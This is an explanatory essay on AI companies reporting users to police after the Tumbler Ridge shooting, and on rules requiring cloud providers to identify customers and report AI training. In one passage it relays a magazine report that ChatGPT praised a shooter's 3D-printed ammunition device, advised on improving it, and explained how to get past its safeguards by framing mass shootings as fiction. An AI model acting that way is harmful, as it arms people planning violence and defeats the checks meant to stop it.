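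The main factual dispute is about what happened inside OpenAI. The company has confirmed that staff considered a referral to police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact Canadian police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia alleges more specifically in its lawsuit that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and that the leaders rejected the advice. If that is true, OpenAI will struggle to defend the decision as the judgment of its trained reviewers. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) notes that no court has yet tested the province's allegations.

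The content of the conversations is less certain. Mother Jones, an American magazine, relied on several unnamed sources when it reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that the chatbot told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

Families filed the first seven lawsuits in a San Francisco federal court on 29 April 2026, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. The families allege that the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). People present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued in the same court on 21 September.

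OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims. It argues in its motions that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Niki Sharma, who was British Columbia's attorney general when the province sued, answered that the United States was where OpenAI decided not to report.

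OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). It has had less success in California, where Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered on 3 December 2026 that most of the chat logs filed in the lawsuits be released on 8 December. She withheld conversations that involved "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making weapons.

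OpenAI argued that the logs should stay secret partly because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) protected them. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This finding concerns what OpenAI proved in a dispute over sealing, so it does not settle whether the Act covers chatbots. Prosecutors who want conversations without a warrant will probably still cite it.

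### How the referral policy changed

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria "more flexible." Reviewers may now refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of planned violence. She wrote that the company would report the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman later told the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

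She said only that the consultation took place "several months ago." Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, the change did not lead it to re-examine an account it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Solomon told Altman he wanted the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the RCMP.

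### A report that led to an arrest

In Florida, OpenAI did report a user, and police arrested him. Darren Zhou, 25, was an analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach. His girlfriend left him in March 2026 and tried to block his calls, but he kept contacting her from temporary numbers. He told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant, describes the plan he typed, which was to wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself.

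OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers examined them, and the company reported them to the FBI. The FBI passed them to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared them with texts Zhou had sent to his former girlfriend. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that the sentence includes two years of electronic monitoring.

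Nobody can know whether Zhou would have carried out the plan. But he had identified a victim, a place, a weapon and a deadline, so his conversations would have met even a strict threshold for reporting. The texts also gave detectives evidence that did not come from OpenAI. His case is therefore a good argument for reporting specific threats, but it lends little support to looser criteria. Because he pleaded guilty, there was no trial ruling on how the police obtained his chats.

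### The emergency exception

If the SCA covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can voluntarily give a conversation to the government only under one of the Act's exceptions. The most relevant exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The provider makes that judgment itself and does not need a warrant. The Act does not require anyone to tell the user.

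The exception covers only communications relating to the emergency, rarely a user's whole history. The danger must also be too urgent to wait for ordinary legal process. Zhou's deadline easily meets this requirement, but Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 are a harder case because OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan. A company that reports people who have mentioned no target, means or timing is therefore approaching the limit of what the Act allows. It takes little risk, because the test is its own good-faith belief and courts do not suppress evidence because of a violation of the Act.

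The Act also complicates reports to foreign police, because it defines a "governmental entity" as an American federal, state or local agency. Read literally, the exception would have let OpenAI send Van Rootselaar's conversations to the FBI, which could have alerted the RCMP, but not directly to the RCMP. OpenAI could still have given the RCMP her name and account details, because the Act restricts sharing non-content records only when the recipient is an American agency. O'Leary promised Canada direct points of contact for its police, so OpenAI will need either a broader reading of the exception or a ruling that the Act does not cover ChatGPT.

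### What police may read after a report

If OpenAI's reviewers read the conversations they sent to the FBI, the private search doctrine let detectives read those conversations without a warrant.

A reviewer might read two conversations about a shooting, and the company might then send police all 400 that the user has ever had. Whether police may read the other 398 is a separate question, and courts disagree about how much of a container officers may search when a private person has searched only part of it. In *United States v. Runyan* (2001), the Fifth Circuit allowed police to look at more files on disks that the defendant's former wife and her friends had already examined, but not to open disks that she and her friends had not examined. In *United States v. Lichtenberger* (2015), a woman showed an officer some images on her boyfriend's laptop. The Sixth Circuit suppressed them because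 the officer could not be virtually certain of seeing only what she had already viewed.

A prosecutor would cite *Runyan* to argue that the whole account is one container, while a defence lawyer would cite *Lichtenberger* to limit the police to the two conversations. The defence has the better argument, because a person's chats may also cover an illness, a divorce and a job application, and a reviewer learns nothing about those from reading the chats about the shooting. Police can avoid the problem by using the two conversations to get a warrant for the others. In a real emergency, the Fourth Amendment lets them act before getting a warrant.

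### Voluntary, encouraged and required reports

Whether OpenAI becomes a government agent depends mainly on who decided it should search. The risk that a court will exclude the evidence increases as officials take over that decision.

| Kind of report | Example | Is the company a government agent? | Risk to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | OpenAI's report on Zhou | Very probably not, if it searched under its own policy and for its own reasons | Low for conversations that employees have read |
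| Encouraged by officials | A request like Solomon's to re-examine a year of flagged messages | Possibly, depending on how far officials shaped the search | Moderate, and higher if the request is specific |
| Required, but only for what the company happens to find | Reports of child abuse images under section 2258A | Probably not, as far as the search is concerned | Low so far, but less certain since *Chatrie* |
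| Required, together with a duty to search | The compulsory railway tests in *Skinner* | Yes | High, if the reports go to police |

The Fourth Amendment does not bind a Canadian minister, but Solomon's request shows what an American official might do. At the government's request, OpenAI would reread conversations it had already dealt with so that police could use the results. A defendant who obtained the request could argue that the second reading was a government search. General appeals carry much less risk. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes Solomon as expecting AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way." An American official who asked only for that would leave the company to decide what to look for and whom to report.

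A law requiring companies to report dangerous conversations could be open to challenge even if, like section 2258A, it did not require them to search. Child abuse images are illegal to possess, whereas most talk of violence is lawful, and much of it is fiction. The law would place companies under a standing order to hand over private writing without a warrant, based on their own suspicion. A defendant could rely on *Chatrie* to challenge that requirement even if the company had searched on its own initiative.

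Congress could reduce the risk by requiring companies to report only the user's identity and a short account of the danger. Police would then need a warrant for the conversation itself. Getting one would delay police in an emergency, although companies could still disclose the conversation under the SCA's emergency exception. If Congress passed a broader statute and a court later struck it down, the good-faith exception would probably still let prosecutors use evidence that police had obtained under the statute before the ruling.

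### Duties to report and duties to warn

The Canadian government reconvened a panel of experts on online harms and threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, according to The Logic. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Either a law that punishes a company after someone dies or one that tells it whom to report would give the company reason to report more people.

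Three American state laws impose related duties, but none would have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. New York and California each require operators of companion chatbots, which are built to meet people's social needs, to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. These procedures must direct users to a crisis service, such as a helpline, but need not include calling the police. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly as failures involving the model, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

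Courts could also impose a duty without legislation. American law does not generally make people liable for failing to warn of someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

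OpenAI disputes that it has any such duty in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. If Florida law applies, the company can cite *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), in which a state appeals court declined to impose the *Tarasoff* duty even on psychiatrists. A chatbot company has a much weaker relationship with its users than a psychiatrist has with a patient, and it has not examined them. Often, no particular victim is identifiable either.

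The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger answer to this defence than most people suing a technology company would, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed this user and considered calling the police. British Columbia argues that by staying silent the company "assumed the risk" of what followed. If courts accept that argument, they should define the duty carefully, because a company that is liable for having reviewed a user could limit its liability by reviewing users less often.

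A broader duty that made OpenAI liable for failing to discover what it *should* have known would expose it to damages for not scanning its users' conversations. Criminal defendants could then cite *United States v. DiTomasso*, the ruling on private parties who face liability if they do not search. The government would answer that a general rule of negligence is not an order to search. That answer seems right if companies can meet the duty in several ways, but less so if scanning is the only realistic way.

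### How many reports would be wrong

As with classifiers for new abuse images, even an accurate detector of murder plots will mostly flag people who aren't planning a murder. Suppose a company has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are plotting to kill someone. A detector that catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 plotters and about one million other people.

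- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- Wrong flags: 999,999,000 × 0.001 = about 1,000,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If the company reported every flag to the police, officers would have roughly a million people to investigate and would still not learn about 100 of the plotters.

Human review greatly improves these figures. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each flagged account, which would take more than 80 people working full time for a year. If they dismiss 99% of the wrong flags and keep 90% of the correct ones, they will report 810 plotters and about 10,000 other people, so about one report in 13 will be correct. To make half of their reports correct, they would have to dismiss more than 99.9% of the wrong flags. Reviewers could hardly be that accurate from text alone, because they usually cannot tell whether a user owns a gun or has threatened anyone before, which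 police can often find out.

Under OpenAI's looser criteria, reviewers no longer need a target, means and timing to refer a user to police. They will miss fewer people who are planning violence but report more people who meant nothing by what they wrote.

Reviewers can also overrule a correct flag. A woman suing OpenAI says the company's system deactivated her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team restored it the next day. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegation that the account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

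### Lives saved and people wrongly reported

The case for reporting is that an AI company may be the only one that knows about a plan. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That is plausible but hard to prove. The police would have had eight months to act, but they would have needed legal grounds to take effective steps such as seizing guns or arranging a psychiatric assessment. Still, reporting takes a company very little effort, and officers may be able to connect the report with things they already know.

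Most of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the user. Armed officers may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of someone in a mental health crisis who might react badly. The user gets no hearing before the company makes its report, and may never learn why the police came. A user who is never charged also has no trial at which to challenge what the company or the police did.

Fear of being reported could make violence harder to prevent. 虎嗅网 warns that users who feel watched may censor themselves, so that people who need help stay hidden. It compares this with the conflict in *Tarasoff* between confidentiality and warning potential victims. OpenAI has tried to limit the problem by reporting threats to other people but not users' thoughts of harming themselves. That distinction will not always work, since Zhou's plan involved both.

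These objections are much weaker for a case like Zhou's than for an account that merely seems troubling. How much weight they deserve depends on facts that only the company and the police have, such as how many users OpenAI refers, how many of them police visit, and how many turn out to be dangerous. O'Leary committed the company to working on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement," and such figures would show whether referrals under the looser criteria lead police to dangerous people or mostly frighten harmless ones.

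### Canadian limits on what police may do with company data

Canadian police face stricter limits than American police on using data from private companies. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. Like the Fourth Amendment, it restrains only the government. But the Supreme Court of Canada has not adopted the American third-party doctrine, so Canadians generally keep this protection when they give information to a business.

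In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police had the internet address of someone sharing child abuse images and asked the internet provider, without a warrant, for the customer's name. The Court held unanimously that this was a search, because the name would link a particular person to his anonymous activity online. American investigators can usually obtain the same information with a subpoena. *R. v. Bykovets* (2024) extended the protection to the internet address itself. Police in Calgary had asked a payment company for the addresses used for fraudulent purchases from a liquor store. The Court held, five to four, that they needed a judge's authorisation. The majority was concerned about how much private companies know about people and how easily they can pass it to the police.

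The Supreme Court of Canada has also rejected the reasoning behind the American private search doctrine. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school technician found nude photographs of a student on a teacher's work laptop, and the school board gave the laptop to the police. The Court held that officers violated the Charter by searching it without a warrant. The board could tell them what it had found, but it could not waive the teacher's privacy rights for him. By the same reasoning, a report from OpenAI could help the RCMP get a warrant, but outside an emergency it would not automatically entitle officers to read everything the company sent. The American rule in *Jacobsen* would let them read, without a warrant, whatever an OpenAI employee had already read.

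Canadian courts can admit evidence even when police obtained it in breach of the Charter. Judges exclude it only if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute, and the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the evidence in both *Spencer* and *Cole*.

Canadian courts also test whether a private party acted for the state by asking whether the search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. A review of old messages that OpenAI carried out because Solomon asked for it would probably count as acting for the state. Regular cooperation with police can also lead to a Charter violation. In *R. v. Orlandis-Habsburgo* (2017), an electricity company had an arrangement with police to share data about customers whose usage suggested that they were growing cannabis. Ontario's Court of Appeal treated the company and the police as acting together and found a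 violation. The direct contacts that OpenAI has promised Canadian police could lead to a similar challenge if officers began to influence which users the company reviewed.

Canada's federal privacy law, like the SCA, lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. But the company must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. A Canadian reported by mistake could therefore learn of the report and complain, while an American might never find out.

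## Rules that make cloud providers identify customers and report AI training

OpenAI reads some of its users' conversations to enforce its own rules. Cloud providers have less reason to look at what their customers compute, and mostly don't. Since 2021, federal officials have tried to make them at least identify their customers. The most ambitious attempt was a rule the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024. It combined a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement, under which a business must verify its customers' identities and keep or report the records, with a duty to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a powerful AI model.

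The government can probably require cloud providers to report facts from their own billing records. Its legal position is weaker if providers must judge what a customer's model could do, and weaker still if they must break into the customer's encrypted work to find out.

### The 2024 proposal

The proposal began as a measure against hackers who launched attacks from rented American servers and moved on before investigators could trace them. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report AI training. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

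The rule would have applied to American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. They would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. They would have had to verify only foreign customers' identities. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. Providers would have had to keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

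A report on a training run was due within 15 days. It would have contained:

- the customer's identity and means of payment, down to a credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access;
- the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, and the model of chip;
- the policies for protecting the trained model's weights, which are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and any serious security breach in the past four years.

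The bureau could then ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer. Violations carried a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

A provider could have taken most of the required information from its accounts, but it would have had to ask the customer about security policies and past breaches. Deciding which runs to report would have been harder. The reporting duty covered any large model with capabilities that "could be used to aid or automate" malicious cyber activity, including finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up passwords and spreading disinformation. Almost any general-purpose model can help someone write a deceptive email. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges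 of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, warned that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model.

The Commerce Secretary was to publish the technical conditions later, and the bureau suggested they might include an amount of computing power. Unlike a test of capabilities, a purely numerical test would not have required the provider to know anything about the model the customer was building.

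Providers had to report only training runs they had "knowledge" of, but the definition of knowledge included awareness that a run was highly probable. Officials could infer that awareness from a provider's "willful avoidance of facts", so a provider that chose not to learn about its largest customers would have taken a legal risk.

### From hackers to China

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms the revocation but still lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures against foreign hackers. The revocation therefore removed the order behind the training reports but not the one behind the identity checks. FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rules, shows no final version of either requirement in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

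By then, officials were more concerned about Chinese companies renting chips that export controls prevented them from buying. In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train certain advanced models for companies headquartered in designated countries. The government never enforced that rule. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip exports to China on condition that the buyer used "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

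A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the rule came out while officials suspected Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

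*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in data centres since 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold if the aggregate is a simple sum. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment for 60 days, so the bureau may still change the rule.

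The November rule omits the most troublesome part of the 2024 proposal. Whether a licence is required depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power, and a provider can establish both without opening the customer's files. But the provider must trace each large customer's ultimate parent company, so the rule will lead to know-your-customer checks even though it does not create a general customer registry.

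Congress has considered going further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. In June, two members introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse of their services.

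The bill's permission matters because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) generally bars providers from voluntarily giving customers' records to an American agency. A court would probably treat a provider that reported under the bill as a private actor, because reporting would be its choice. But removing a legal barrier can count as government encouragement, as it did in *Skinner*, the railway testing case, especially if regulators also claim a right to the results or press providers to search.

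### What a provider can learn from a bill

The idea of checking cloud customers for AI safety reasons predates the Commerce proposal. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed it from banking and proposed that providers verify customers above a high threshold of computing power, keep records, and report those matching "high-risk" profiles set by the government. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a provider can cut off a cloud account at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

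*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and several colleagues, developed the scheme and gave providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. Verifying is the most intrusive, since it can mean checking whether a customer's work is really training. They suggested checking this from technical signs, such as how heavily a job uses the chips, without reading the data.

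Egan and Heim based their threshold on the total number of computing operations, because providers charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Executive Order 14110 had used 10^26 operations as its interim threshold. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

- Speed: 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second
- Time to reach the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days
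- Amount billed: 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 289 days = about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, 69 million chip-hours would cost almost $140 million. No provider could overlook a bill that large, so the provider can detect the run without reading any of the customer's data.

The estimate is rough because the provider knows how fast a chip can run but not how much useful work the customer gets from it. If each chip could do 10^15 operations a second at full speed, the same bill would mean 5 × 10^25 operations at 20% efficiency, which is below the threshold, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, which is above it. A provider could therefore treat anything close to the threshold as a possible training run.

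Billing records also cannot show what the operations were for. A company that uses its chips to answer millions of questions from the public may perform as many operations as one training a new model. A customer who wants to avoid notice can rent 2,500 chips from each of four providers, each of which would see only a quarter of the work. To catch that customer, the providers would have to compare records or send them to a central office, which would then hold a list of everyone using large amounts of computing power.

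A fixed threshold also covers more people as chips improve. A hundred thousand newer chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would pass 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. Otherwise, a rule written for a handful of developers would come to cover hundreds of ordinary businesses.

### Bank reports, hotel registers and junkyards

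The closest precedent for compulsory reports is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep the kind of records later at issue in *Miller* (1976), and Treasury regulations made them report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank, a trade association, some depositors and a civil liberties group challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it. The Court held that requiring banks to keep records was not a search, because officials still needed legal process to see them. It found the reporting requirement reasonable because each bank was a party to the transactions and the government may require businesses to report on their dealings.

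Commerce's proposal takes the same approach, and its identity checks would very probably survive under *Shultz*. *Shultz* only partly covers the reports on training runs, because a provider is a party to the rental of chips, as a bank is to a large deposit, but not to the customer's decisions about how to design or protect a model.

*Shultz* is also narrower than it seems. The Court did not decide the depositors' own challenge to the domestic reports, because none of them had said they made transactions large enough to be reported. *Miller* later weakened claims like theirs. Two justices in the *Shultz* majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, joined it on the understanding that the reports covered only large sums. They warned that a much wider duty would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. A reporting duty for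 cloud providers would meet that concern if it had a high computing threshold, but not if it covered every customer who rented a few chips.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how officials may inspect records that a business must keep. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. Hotel owners challenged the inspections but not the duty to keep the register. The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, because they had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. Police could provide that chance by issuing an administrative subpoena that the owner could challenge, and they could guard the register in the meantime if they feared tampering.

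The follow-up demands in Commerce's proposal look vulnerable under *Patel*. The bureau could ask a provider for further information about national security concerns, and the provider had to answer within 15 days. Failure to file a report was punishable. A provider could contest the penalty, but only by writing to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had made the demand. Letting the provider take an objection to an independent judge first would fix the problem with little downside, because its billing records are unlikely to disappear in two weeks.

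However, *Patel* protected the hotels, not their guests. A cloud customer would depend on the provider to object, and not all providers do. When the Department of Homeland Security used a customs law to seek a journalist's records, Google refused but T-Mobile complied.

The government could try to avoid *Patel* by arguing that cloud computing is a closely regulated industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court allowed such inspections when the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise visits are necessary to make the regulation work, and the statute limits inspectors closely enough to take the place of a warrant.

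In *Patel*, the majority counted only four industries that the Court had ever treated as closely regulated: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although hotels need licences and must follow many rules. Cloud computing has even less regulation of its own, and nobody needs a federal licence to train a model. Congress could require one, and supporters would say that a dangerous model threatens the public at least as much as a mine does. Even then, the government would have to show why it needed surprise inspections when monthly bills would reveal the same training run.

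Many of the customers Commerce had in mind could not rely on any of these cases. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that a Mexican citizen could not invoke the Fourth Amendment against a search of his homes in Mexico. It has also said that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights. The November rule, which concerns companies based in embargoed countries, is therefore safer from constitutional challenge than a domestic registry would be. American providers, however, keep their own rights when they have to report on foreigners.

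### Chips that report their location

A rule on remote access is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Bills introduced in 2025, including the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. A dispute about lobster boats in Maine is a useful comparison because it also concerns a device that a business must carry and that reports its position to the government.

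Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a tracker that records their position about once a minute. Regulators want the data to manage lobster stocks and to reduce the danger fishing gear poses to whales. Several lobstermen sued in 2024, objecting that the device also tracked them when they used their boats for pleasure. A federal judge dismissed the case that year, treating lobstering as a closely regulated industry under *Burger*. The lobstermen lost their appeal and then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (petition No. 25-1105).

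The Fifth Circuit had been much more sceptical of a similar rule for charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), it struck down a requirement to transmit each boat's location. It based its decision on the statute and on failures in the rulemaking, but added that the rule had "very likely" violated the Fourth Amendment. It doubted that a history of regulating commercial fishing made charter boats closely regulated too.

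The argument that succeeded in Maine is hard to apply to data centres because they have no comparable history of licensing and inspection. But a chip's location reveals far less than a boat's. A tracker on a lobster boat also follows the lobsterman aboard, while a chip in a data centre stays in a rack for years, often at a publicly known address. *Chatrie* protects location data because it exposes people's movements and associations, and a signal confirming that 5,000 chips are still in the same building exposes neither.

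Whether a locator is installed before or after a sale may also matter. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that police searched a car when they attached a tracker to it. But in *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a can of chemicals, with the seller's permission, before a suspect bought it. The Court found that handing over the can violated nobody's rights, though monitoring the beeper inside a private house was a search. A chip with a locator built in at the factory resembles the can. The government would have a good case for locators on large shipments of data centre chips, particularly exported ones, but a poor case for locators in graphics cards that people use at home.

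### Looking inside the workload

Someone has to inspect a customer's workload, meaning its code, training data and model, to learn whether the customer is training a model to attack computer networks or to predict the weather. Bills and locations don't show this. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) makes the fullest argument that a government order to inspect workloads could be unconstitutional. The argument has four parts, three about customers' rights and one about providers' rights.

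The first question is whether the company or the government is searching. Courts have accepted that companies scan for child abuse images for their own reasons, and in *United States v. Bebris* (2021) Facebook's statement that it had a business purpose was enough to show this. Cloud providers would struggle to make the same statement because they monitor usage for performance, capacity and security, but have given no public sign that they examine the models customers train. If a new law made them start, the search would look like the government's. A provider could answer that it wants to enforce its terms, which prohibit illegal and harmful uses. After *Skinner*, that answer would help only if the law let the provider choose whether to search.

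Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it required them to report what they knew, not to search. This gives too little weight to the proposal's definition of knowledge, under which a provider could have faced penalties for avoiding learning about a suspicious customer. Its lawyers would probably have told it to investigate, and a defendant could then compare it to the private party in *DiTomasso*, who would have faced liability for not searching. A duty triggered only by actual knowledge, like the one for child abuse images, would be less open to this argument.

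Lu also argues that technical protection strengthens the customer's claim to privacy. The large providers encrypt stored data, and customers can keep the keys so that the provider cannot read it. Data normally has to be decrypted while a chip works on it, but confidential computing does this work in an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot read. Before sending any data, the customer's software can check a signed statement from the hardware about what is running there. Lu compares these protections to locking a briefcase, which courts have long treated as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy.

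Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles writing in a foreign language and the police are free to translate what they lawfully hold. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a modern key. Even if Kerr is right about decoding, officials must first get the encrypted files from the provider. *Chatrie*, decided after Lu wrote, makes it likely that compelling a provider to hand over a customer's private files is a search whether or not the files are encrypted. The emails in *Warshak* were unencrypted and still required a warrant. Encryption may therefore matter less for the customer's rights than for whether the provider is able to comply.

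The main objection to applying *Chatrie* here is that the customers are mostly companies. The majority was worried about visits to psychiatrists and political meetings, a concern that doesn't apply to companies. In *Shultz*, the Court repeated an older statement that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. But companies have Fourth Amendment rights. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court held that a fire inspector needed a warrant to enter a locked commercial warehouse over the owner's objection. A company's unreleased model and training data are more like the contents of that warehouse than like a bank deposit slip. Justice Gorsuch's approach in *Chatrie*, which depends on who owns the data, would suit a corporate customer better than the majority's, because the large providers' terms leave customers in control of their content. A hospital that trains a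 model on patients' records could rely on both approaches.

A court would therefore probably require a warrant, or at least some independent review, before officials could compel access to a workload. A regulator could get approval more easily than police could get a warrant, because judges can approve safety inspections without evidence that a particular business has broken the law.

Lu concedes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect usage totals, because providers need them to run their services and bill customers. *Chatrie* does not change that for monthly totals. More detailed records could be protected. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city's electricity company conducted a search by recording each home's consumption every 15 minutes, since the pattern showed when people were home and what they were doing.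 The court allowed the search because its purpose was to manage the grid, but said the result might change if the readings became more frequent or easily available to police. Second-by-second records of chip activity could similarly reveal how a customer designs its models, and Commerce's proposed log of every access could show when and where individual employees worked.

Providers might also argue that customers agreed to inspection in their contracts. Lu finds that argument weak for cloud services, because none of the three largest providers says in its terms that it will monitor content for the police.

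Her last point concerns the First Amendment, which protects companies against compelled speech as well as censorship. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts that are not unduly burdensome to report. Lu expects usage figures to pass that test. Courts might be stricter about a requirement to report that a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because that is a judgment. The Ninth Circuit supported a similar distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), when it found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism.

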